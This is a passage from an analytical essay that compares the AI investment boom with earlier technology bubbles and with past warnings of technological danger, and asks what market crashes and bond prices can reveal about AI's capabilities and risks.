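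Coffman and Odlyzko did best, because they estimated the technology's growth separately from the industry's capacity. In 1998 they called a yearly doubling "fantastically fast" by the standards of communications and predicted that data traffic would overtake phone calls in about 2002. They also showed that the industry's preferred growth figure was far too high. Even they misjudged how people would use the internet. In 2001 they thought streaming audio and video were unlikely to dominate its traffic, but video now accounts for most of it.

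### How far the comparison goes

Coy expects AI to follow the same path, with losses for investors and large gains for the public. The internet is a precedent for that outcome and a second case, after the railways, of investors overpaying for a technology powerful enough to change society.

But people remember those two booms partly because the technologies succeeded. Coffman and Odlyzko list communications technologies that once seemed just as promising, including the Picturephone and the "500 channels to the home" that cable companies promised in the early 1990s. The channels led to large losses, and phone companies tried several times before 2000 to sell video calls but found little demand. Early growth doesn't guarantee success. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, and if that had continued, Americans would have owned 200 billion by 2000.

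An investor in 1970 could not have used the success of the railways to tell which of these technologies would last. The internet's success is no better a guide to whether AI will become as capable as its makers expect, or whether anyone could control it if it did.

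## What larger samples of technology booms show

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compared the AI buildout with canals, railroads and the internet, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). All three technologies outlived their crashes, so the comparison leaves out any technology that didn't survive one.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to show why studying only winners can mislead. If a breeder finds that most winners of the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, ate more oats than vegetables, the breeder still can't conclude that oats make horses fast without knowing what the losers ate. Likewise, to judge what a crash implies about a technology, researchers need to look at technologies that crashed and never recovered, and at others that spread without a bubble.

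Many technology booms have ended in disappointment. Shares in Ballard Power Systems, a Canadian maker of hydrogen fuel cells, lost more than 90% of their value after 2000, and hydrogen cars still make up far less than 1% of car sales. Shares in 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers, fell by about as much between 2014 and 2016. Factories use 3D printers, but most homes never got one. The Daily Upside's *Tech FOMO Can Hurt on the Comedown. Can the Cycle Be Broken?* lists blockchain (the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and the metaverse alongside the dot-coms. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected people to work and socialise in virtual worlds, and the division responsible has since lost more than $60 billion.

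Someone who compared AI only with these cases would expect it to disappoint. Larger samples avoid some of this cherry-picking, though most have their own selection problem.

### How often booms end in busts

William Gildea of the research group Exponential View has made the broadest count of technology booms. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that he studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

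That works out at about 150 booms that ended in a bust and about 50 that didn't. The 58% figure covers only the busts, so it overstates what investors should expect from a boom whose outcome they don't yet know.

By contrast, *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) finds that bubbles are extremely rare. Booms in its data don't reliably predict crashes, but they do predict bigger movements in both directions. An earlier Goetzmann study covered 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After prices had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only 10% of the time, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*.

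Much of the disagreement probably comes from how a bubble is defined. Goetzmann and colleagues count one only if the crash reverses the earlier gains. If a share rises from $100 to $400 and then falls by 58%, to $168, most people would call that a bust. But someone who bought at $100 is still 68% ahead, so it isn't a bubble on the stricter definition. Goetzmann's 10% also refers to whole national markets, which include banks and food companies, so a collapse in a single industry may not show up. Gildea's figure is therefore the better guide to AI shares, while Goetzmann's is more useful for a broad index.

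Gildea's figure is harder to rely on because the article doesn't explain how he chose the 800 technologies or what he counted as a bust. The 200 booms are also not independent, since a count by technology can include the same financial panic several times. The crash of 1929, for example, hit makers of cars, radios and aircraft at the same time.

The AI boom shares two features with past busts, according to Warren and Gildea. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. Demand looks healthier than it did in past busts, when companies built ahead of paying customers. By their estimate, revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. To cover the data centers committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold over the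 two years.

All these numbers concern the chance of a crash. To learn what a crash would imply about AI, a researcher would also have to record which of the 800 technologies eventually did what their promoters promised, and compare the rate of busts among those that did and those that didn't.

### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch, who also worked on the study of dot-com survival, tried more carefully to include technologies without bubbles. They used the economic literature on long waves of growth to select 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

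Some very important technologies had no bubble. Researchers found no speculative activity around insulin, although it saved the lives of diabetic children, and no boom and bust around the laser. Radio had an enormous bubble. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, it didn't regain its peak until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television.

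Goldfarb and Kirsch think a bubble is more likely when nobody knows which companies will profit, investors can buy shares in companies devoted to the technology, there is a good story to tell about it, and many inexperienced people are investing. None of these conditions measures how capable the technology is.

Their best example is electric lighting. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy locals financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone traded. When a London company began selling the same system, investors could easily buy shares in it and its many offshoots. The London exchange listed small companies, and it settled trades only every two weeks, which let people buy shares they couldn't yet afford. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital.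 In mid-May the London Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

The lamps were equally good in both cities, and the crash reflected the rules of the London stock exchange, so a Londoner would have been wrong to take it as evidence against electric light. But the crash did affect the technology afterwards. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that discouraged electric lighting, and according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York lit up. This is an early case of the political backlash that Leicht fears for AI.

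The study has two weaknesses. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it involved a compelling story and an influx of novices, so their finding that stories and novices cause bubbles is partly true by definition. They also drew their sample from lists of innovations that economists already considered important, although it includes some disappointments, such as the Wankel rotary engine. The sample shows that a technology can succeed with or without a bubble, but it has too few failures to show whether bubbles are more common among them.

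### Twelve crashes

In *The Bubble Triangle*, the first chapter of *Boom and Bust* (2020), Will Quinn and John Turner of Queen's University Belfast included only cases in which prices had at least doubled in under three years and then at least halved within three years. New companies or securities must also have come to market during the boom. Quinn and Turner call any such rise and fall a "bubble", whether or not the price had exceeded fundamental value.

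Their table has twelve entries, from the Mississippi Bubble of 1719–20 to the Chinese share booms of 2007 and 2015. Four are closely connected with new technology: railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s, several new industries in the 1920s, and the internet and telecoms in the 1990s. Financial crises followed the railway and 1920s booms, but not the bicycle boom or the 1990s boom. Most of the remaining eight had more to do with government policy, property or finance, so bubbles can form without new technology.

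The bicycle mania shows that many companies can go bankrupt even when their product is good. Quinn told The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?* that about 400 small bicycle companies in Birmingham had gone public, and that three quarters of them were bankrupt about a year later. But the safety bicycle, with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres, was a very good machine. Cyclists still ride versions of it, and the industry's skills helped to start car manufacturing.

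Turner says technology bubbles tend to leave something useful behind. That is true of his four cases, but four is a small sample, and each case had to be large enough for historians to find share prices. Quinn and Turner admit they may have missed bubbles for which nobody has collected the data. They also included only booms that crashed, so their book can't be used to estimate how likely a boom is to crash.

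### Deutsche Bank's five signals

Around the start of December 2026, Deutsche Bank published a study of 19 general-purpose technologies (those with uses throughout the economy), including railways, electricity and semiconductors. The Chinese news agency Cailian reported that the analysts looked for five signals in share prices.

| Signal | Present for AI? |
|---|---|
| Shares in the new technology have doubled in two years | Yes |
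| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over those two years | Yes |
| The price-earnings ratio, adjusted for the business cycle, is over 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| The sector's largest companies have pulled well ahead of its smaller ones (by 25% in two years) | No |
| The number of qualifying companies has doubled in three years | No |

In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. The analysts don't expect an immediate crash, because a recession or a shortage of funding usually set off earlier shakeouts, and they consider both unlikely soon. They have also seen almost no bankruptcies or forced mergers among AI companies so far.

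Accounts of the study differ on market concentration. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, includes growing concentration among the warning signs, but Cailian reports that AI-related shares have fallen from 37% of the value of the 100 largest American companies in 2025 to about 30%. Railway companies once made up nearly 80%.

The first two signals overlap, so three signals are less impressive than they sound. If AI shares double while the rest of the market rises by a third or less, both of those signals appear. A sample of 19 technologies also can't include many past cycles with exactly three signals, so the 67% probably rests on a handful of cases.

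The timing estimates cover only information technologies, an even smaller group. Their shares typically peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after launch. If the launch was ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the peak would come in spring 2028. By the tenth year, the median technology had lost half of its relative gains.

Deutsche Bank's sample includes only technologies that became important enough to count as general-purpose, so it provides no evidence about failures. A bubble should greatly lower an estimate of AI's danger only if investors rarely overpay for powerful technologies, but in this sample, share prices fell sharply even for technologies that transformed the economy. The analysts write that a mature share boom is no reason to think AI will fail to change productivity.

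### Perez's two phases

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez offers a theory of why successful technologies so often have crashes. She divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions, each lasting roughly half a century. Each begins with an installation phase, in which investors pay for experiments and infrastructure, get carried away, and build too much, which leads to a crash. Governments then regulate finance, and power passes from speculators to the managers of productive companies. In the deployment phase that follows, businesses and consumers across the economy learn to use the infrastructure, and the benefits reach more people.

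HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs Part 4* (2026) treats the rush to build data centers as typical of an early installation phase. Perez has disagreed with that kind of reading. In a 2024 essay, she described AI as part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971. By her dating, that revolution has already had its great crash.

The main criticism of the theory is that it has few cases and flexible dates. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984 that anyone who believes in long technological waves has to explain why they recur and why they take as long as they do. With five revolutions, chosen in hindsight, a crash is easy to find near the middle of each. If a golden age fails to follow, defenders can say the turning point is taking longer than usual.

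The record of the internet fits poorly with Perez's theory that a golden age follows the crash. American productivity grew quickly from 1995 to 2004, both before and after the crash, then slowed when, on her theory, deployment should have raised it. Britain's railways fit only a little better, since companies more than doubled the network while their shares were falling. Perez is probably right that speculators sometimes pay for infrastructure that others use later, but a crash does not reliably bring a golden age, nor does it show that a technology has proved its worth.

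### Whether the hype cycle exists

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. Her curve runs from an "innovation trigger" through a "peak of inflated expectations" and a "trough of disillusionment" to a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner's analysts mark where they think each technology stands on the curve.

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer objected that the hype cycle combines a burst of public excitement and the gradual maturing of a technology in one curve, without a theory of how the two are related. They also followed technologies through successive charts and found that many didn't move along the curve as the model implies. Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert again found inconsistencies in Gartner's records in *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016). They suggested that researchers study peaks and disappointments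 where they occur, without assuming that every technology goes through the full cycle.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, that had completed the cycle even roughly as predicted. Over 50 appeared for only one year. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Many others come into wide use without this rise and fall.

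These tests depend on the judgment of Gartner's analysts, who may drop a technology from a chart to make room for another. Even so, the tests make it hard to treat the curve as a law. If enthusiasm for AI fell, it might or might not recover.

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold that year.

### AI's own winters

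AI funding has crashed before. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then cut AI funding at all but a few universities. American military funders also cut back in the mid-1970s, and the period became known as the first AI winter.

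Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides, has to consider about 1.8 billion sequences (35⁶). Looking eight moves ahead takes about 2.3 trillion. Methods that worked on toy problems became impractical on real ones, and Lighthill was right that the computers of 1973 weren't powerful enough to handle them.

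The second boom, in the 1980s, had more commercial success. Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. One, XCON, checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and understand language, and the American military started its own large programme a year later.

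Expert systems failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and they were expensive to maintain because people had to revise the rules whenever the business changed. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough to run them, and funding for AI fell again.

The table compares some promises from these decades with what happened.

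| Promise | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will translate important kinds of text (Leon Dostert, 1954) | Within 3–5 years | Useful online services in the 2000s, much more fluent ones from about 2016 |
| A computer will be world chess champion (Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958) | By 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1958) | By 1968 | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996; AI systems proved much more in 2026 |
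| Machines will do any work a person can do (Simon, 1965) | By 1985 | Not yet |
| A military vehicle will drive itself across country (US Strategic Computing programme, 1983) | By the early 1990s | Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005 |
| Computers will converse and interpret pictures (Japan's fifth-generation project, 1982) | By the early 1990s | Widely available by the early 2020s |

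Most of these promises came true, but 10 to 60 years late. The first AI winter began with a judgment about research, not a fall in share prices, so it wasn't a financial bubble. It is still a direct test of what people can infer when AI falls short of its promises. Someone who read the Lighthill report in 1973 would have been largely right to expect little from AI for the next twenty years, but wrong to conclude that computers would never play championship chess or translate a newspaper.

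AI's methods have changed more than its goals. Zhang (2026), in *人工智能70年* ("Seventy Years of AI"), reports on a history of the field's first 70 years by the Deutsche Bank strategist Adrian Cox, who describes how symbolic logic and expert systems gave way to statistical learning, then deep learning and now large language models. Cox thinks another approach may replace language models. Deep learning descends from neural networks, which most researchers had given up on by the early 1970s.

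Growth in computing power accounts for much of the difference. Cox reports that the computing used to train leading systems grew about 1.4-fold a year before deep learning and has grown about fourfold a year since. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives a 29-fold increase and the later rate a millionfold increase.

This history gives some support to McNamee's suspicion that language models are a dead end, since every earlier approach eventually met its limits. It gives less reason to dismiss the danger. After the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, researchers had to wait years for computers fast enough to make neural networks work well. If language models stalled in 2027, researchers looking for a replacement could start with the data centers already built during the boom.

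## Warnings of danger made during earlier booms

Those samples record which technologies crashed and which eventually worked, but not which ones did harm. A more direct test of the bubble argument is to look at booms during which people warned that the technology was dangerous, and check whether the bust indicated who was right.

### Penny uranium shares

The US government needed uranium for nuclear weapons, and after the Second World War its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) deliberately started a mining rush. It guaranteed minimum prices, built roads and mills, and promised $10,000 bonuses for new deposits of high-grade ore, as Ringholz describes in *Uranium Mining in Utah* (1994).

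In 1952 an unemployed geologist found a rich deposit near Moab, Utah, and promoters were soon selling one-cent shares in uranium claims. Established brokers were reluctant to handle one of the first issues, so a young agent sold $10,000 of it in a week from a friend's coffee shop, according to Powell's *San Juan County, Utah*. Daily sales of uranium shares rose from 200,000 in March 1954 to 7 million in May. Timco shares rose 6,900% above their offering price, according to the *History of Public Land Law Development*.

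Buyers of uranium shares had very little information about the companies. According to the Grand County volume of the *Utah Centennial County History Series* (1996), national security rules prevented even honest mining companies from publishing details of their reserves. Lees (1974), in *Utah's uranium boom and penny stocks*, tried to explain the price movements with standard stock-market models but gave up because most of the companies had no profits or production to analyse. In an August 1955 speech, *Some Problems Confronting the SEC*, the securities regulator Clarence Adams quoted a Senate finding that uranium made up about half of all small share offerings. He added that underwriters' commissions and expenses could take almost a third of the money raised in some offerings.

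The market had slowed by the beginning of 1956. That year the AEC announced that it had plenty of uranium and advised producers not to expand, according to Sorensen's *Wonder Mineral*. Most of the penny shares did not survive past 1958.

In July 1955, while the boom was still going, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race." The table shows what happened to the shares and how many warheads the United States had. The warhead figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

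| Year | Uranium shares | US nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | First penny shares on sale | 1,169 |
| 1954 | Up to 7 million sold in a day | 1,703 |
| 1956 | Market in a slump | 3,692 |
| 1958 | Most penny shares close to worthless | 7,345 |
| 1960 | – | 18,638 |
| 1967 | – | 31,255 |
| 2023 | – | 3,748 |

The arsenal grew fivefold in the four years after the slump. The shares lost their value because the AEC already had enough uranium and stopped encouraging new mines, which should have made the manifesto's readers more worried. The number of warheads fell decades later, as the Cold War ended and governments agreed to cut their arsenals.

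Nobody knows whether the manifesto's strongest claim was right, since no nuclear war has taken place. The signatories mainly feared radioactive dust. Later research suggests that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve billions of people, but that some people would probably survive. The danger of a catastrophic war was real even if extinction was unlikely.

Health scientists had also warned since the 1940s that radiation in the uranium mines threatened the miners, and doctors had already documented many cancer deaths among miners in central Europe. Ringholz writes that the AEC, the states and the companies all refused to take responsibility for ventilation until hundreds of uranium miners had died of lung cancer. Congress did not pass a law to compensate miners until 1990. The share crash did little to reduce the danger to miners, because the AEC kept buying uranium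 until 1970.

### Reactors nobody wanted to finish

The civilian nuclear industry had a boom ten years later. General Electric set it off in 1963 by offering an entire power plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

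American utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965. They ordered 68 in the next three years and 106 from 1971 to 1973. Manufacturers were soon designing reactors of 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had run one larger than 200. In early 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000.

The oil crisis that autumn raised utilities' fuel bills and borrowing costs, and a recession reduced demand for electricity. From 1975 to 1978 utilities ordered only 11 reactors. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, 45% of all the capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). This was a boom in orders more than in share prices, though most utilities' shares had also fallen well below the book value of their assets.

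Utilities blamed about half of the reactor cancellations on lower demand and 44 on a shortage of money. They also said changing regulations had contributed to 37. Some of those regulations responded to safety problems that engineers had found in working reactors, so the danger helped cause the bust. If AI shares fell because a model had done serious damage and governments had restricted the industry, the crash would be evidence for the warnings about AI.

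Critics of nuclear power had warned since the 1960s that a reactor's core could overheat and melt. Supporters agreed that this was possible but thought it very unlikely. In 1975 a study for the government estimated the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. On March 28, 1979, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of fewer than 500 years, so the study's estimate implied at most a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by then.

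The critics were therefore right to doubt the estimate, but the plant's containment building held in most of the radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. A physicist in *The China Syndrome*, a film released twelve days before the accident, had said that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

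The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, came closer to that description. It killed about 30 people within months, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 from their homes. United Nations agencies later estimated that the radiation might kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. The Soviet reactor had a different design and no comparable containment building. The Soviet Union had no stock market, so no share price could have reflected the risk.

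The American nuclear bust reduced the overall danger by leaving fewer reactors that could melt down. About 100 were running in the United States in 2000, a tenth of what the AEC had expected, so there were about a tenth as many chances of a meltdown. But the bust did not make each finished reactor any safer. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partially melted down four years later.

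### Tunnels and collisions

The first British railways drew predictions of physical harm as well as of profit. Some doctors feared that the foul air, darkness and sudden cold of tunnels would make passengers ill. Dionysius Lardner's figures had encouraged railway investors to expect more passengers. By the usual account, he also told Parliament that a train whose brakes failed in the planned Box Tunnel would come out at 120 miles an hour. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the line's engineer, pointed out that Lardner had left out friction and air resistance.

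In 1837 a group of medical men went through a tunnel under Primrose Hill in London and reported that it was no more dangerous than an open railway or an ordinary road. Millions of passengers later confirmed this. The question of whether railway tunnels were safe had been largely settled eight years before railway shares peaked.

People who worried about railway accidents had better evidence. A locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830. In May 1842 a train from Versailles to Paris derailed and caught fire, killing at least 50 people, many of them because the company had locked the carriage doors. The clergyman Sydney Smith then wrote to the newspapers to attack the Great Western Railway for locking its passengers in too.

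The accidents continued long after railway shares crashed. In the 1870s trains killed more than 1,000 people a year in Britain, most of them railway workers or people on the tracks. In 1889, nearly 40 years after the shares reached their lowest point, about 80 people died in a collision near Armagh, many of them children on a Sunday school outing. Parliament then made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

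The false fear and the true one concerned the same trains, so the fall in railway shares could not have told them apart.

### Two digits for the year

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, a program that used these dates to calculate ages would have given the age of someone born in 1950 as minus 50 (00 − 50). People feared that such errors would stop payments, power stations and telephone networks all at once. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a US Senate committee called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis".

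The Y2K bug caused little disruption on January 1, 2000. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists late payments from the public health insurance programme Medicare, double credit card charges, a weakened spy satellite system and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. Organisations fixed most of the faults quickly.

One explanation is that the repairs worked. The United States had spent about $100 billion on them, and the committee judged the money well spent. The faults that still occurred show that the problem existed, and presumably there would have been many more if nobody had corrected the programs.

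The other explanation is that the warnings were exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (small computers built into other equipment) to fail. Tests later in 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, or 10 chips in a million instead of at least 20,000. Countries that had prepared much less than the United States also had surprisingly little trouble, although the lack of repairs should have mattered most there.

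The committee gave several explanations for this. Some countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, having learned from the mistakes of those that started earlier. Others set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or ran equipment by hand. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had found some there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their faults, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

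Bennett's committee had spent two years urging people to prepare, so it had an interest in concluding that the preparations were necessary. But it also published the chip figures, which weakened its case. The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right, since the faults in business software were real and expensive to ignore, but the fear that chips would fail everywhere was badly wrong. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was necessary, because no large economy left its software unrepaired.

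All this became clear ten weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. Someone who had waited for the dot-com crash to judge whether the Year 2000 warnings were hype would have learned nothing new. The Year 2000 case is also a weaker test than the others, because the warnings were about old programs in banks and factories, while investors were excited about new internet companies.

### Bill Joy's three technologies

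Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms and molecules) were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose computers ran many of the early websites. His long essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, appeared in the April 2000 issue, which went on sale on Monday, March 13, the first trading day after the Nasdaq's peak (Markoff, 2000). Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference run by George Gilder, one of the telecoms boom's best-known promoters.

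Joy thought these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires rare materials and large factories, so mainly governments can build one, but a small group with the right knowledge might be able to misuse the new technologies. A bomb also explodes only once, while a virus or a self-copying machine can multiply. Joy wanted people to give up research in the most dangerous areas.

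Sun's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by the autumn of 2002. Joy's warnings fared differently from one another.

| Technology | Joy's warning | At the market's low in 2002 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | By 2030, computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 could run machines that displace people | Computers only a few times faster | One AI chip does roughly a million times as many calculations a second, though less precise ones; machines have not displaced humanity |
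| Genetic engineering | A small group could design and release a plague | Researchers had just built a working poliovirus | Researchers have also built horsepox, a relative of smallpox; no confirmed epidemic from an engineered germ |
| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth | No such machine | No such machine |

The poliovirus is the clearest of these examples. In July 2002, less than three months before the Nasdaq reached its low, scientists in New York State announced that they had made the virus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by mail. They had gained one of the abilities that Joy feared at a time when investors were deeply pessimistic about technology.

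In a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Brown and Duguid thought that people who predict the future from technology alone, whether hopefully or fearfully, overlook how society responds to it. This is a fair criticism of Joy, who said little about how institutions might adapt. But the two forecasts failed for different reasons, since home reactors were never practical, while nuclear weapons existed and governments could have used them on any day.

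### Grey goo

Joy took his fear of nanotechnology from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* imagined tiny machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of materials. People called this outcome "grey goo".

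The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if someone can build the first machine and the machine can find enough energy and raw material. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that no tool could place atoms one at a time as Drexler proposed, because the tool's own atoms would take up too much room and stick to the atoms it was moving. Drexler answered that enzymes already assemble molecules without such a tool. In June 2004 he and a colleague published a paper arguing that nanotechnology would not need self-copying machines, since factories could use equipment fixed in place, which could not escape.

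On July 29, 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a review of nanotechnology. They found no evidence that anyone could build self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and recommended paying more attention to ordinary nanoparticles, which might be toxic.

Six days later, the nanotechnology boom suffered its best-known setback when Nanosys, a Californian start-up, withdrew its planned share sale, citing "adverse market conditions", Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. The company had planned to raise about $100 million by selling 6.25 million shares at $15 to $17 each. By August 20, one index of nanotechnology shares had fallen 42% in six months, while the Nasdaq had fallen about 10%, according to the same publication's *After Nanosys IPO withdrawal*. MIT Technology Review's *Public Markets* later described the episode as perhaps a reality check.

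In this case the shares and the fear collapsed at almost the same time. Someone who concluded from the fall in shares that the fear was nonsense would have been right, but only by luck. Investors were avoiding risky new companies in general that August, and Nanosys was never trying to build self-copying machines. It went on to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colour of television screens.

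Later evidence better supported the review's less dramatic warning. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type as a possible cause of cancer.

### The cases side by side

All the booms described so far ended in a bust, but two other technologies that drew warnings did not go through one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and there was no speculative boom and bust in CFCs between the warning and that report. Biologists also worried in the mid-1970s that splicing genes into bacteria might start an epidemic, which hasn't happened in 50 years. Genentech, which led the new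 gene-splicing industry, sold shares to the public in 1980, and in 1990 the drug company Roche paid $2.1 billion for a majority of it.

| | The boom ended in a bust | No bust |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Nuclear war; radiation in uranium mines; reactor accidents; railway accidents; date errors in business software | Damage to the ozone layer from CFCs |
| **The danger was unfounded, or hasn't appeared** | Illness from railway tunnels; mass failure of embedded chips; grey goo | Epidemics from gene splicing |

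Joy's fears about robots and engineered plagues aren't in the table because it is too early to place them.

These cases can't reliably show whether a bust is evidence for or against a danger. A bust followed five of the six real dangers and three of the four others, which would make a bust slight evidence that a danger is real. But adding leaded petrol and asbestos, two more real dangers whose makers prospered for decades after the first warnings, would change five in six to five in eight and reverse that conclusion. The result also depends on how the cases are divided, since the railways and the Year 2000 problem each appear twice. People also remember warnings that came true or were spectacularly wrong, and forget most of the rest.

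These cases are few and hand-picked, but they are enough to show that a bust doesn't settle whether warnings about a technology were right. Some booms that went bust had prompted warnings that were right (upper left cell), and others had prompted warnings that were hype (lower left cell). To find out how often each occurs, a researcher would need a list of warnings drawn up without knowing how they turned out, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

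A list of past warnings would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Every past warning that humanity would soon die out has been wrong or is still unresolved, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true. The chemists and physicists who examined grey goo took a better approach than counting when they asked how the self-replicating machines would work, and they found a step that nobody knew how to carry out.

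## What bond and share prices say about AI's future

Few investors could examine an AI system the way those scientists examined grey goo, but many stand to gain or lose money depending on what AI does. Economists have therefore tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from market prices. Government bonds are a good place to start because their payments don't depend on which AI company succeeds or how much it charges.

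### Why prosperity and extinction both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. If a bond yields 5% a year and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is about 3%. Standard economic theory links this rate to what people expect of the future:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much less people value spending because it comes a year later), δ is the yearly probability of human extinction, and *g* is yearly income growth. γ measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone whose income rises by 1% values another dollar about 1% less.

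People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

| What people expect | ρ | δ | γ*g* | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% growth | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
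| 30% growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

The last row is the benchmark for transformative AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Economists disagree about γ, and the paper gives a range of about 0.5 to 5, so 10% growth could mean a real rate anywhere from 6% to 51%, all far above today's rates. But a very high rate could mean that investors expected either prosperity or extinction.

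The formula leaves out uncertainty. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth. With a γ of 2, expected growth of 5% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points gives a real rate of 3%, the same as steady growth of 1%.

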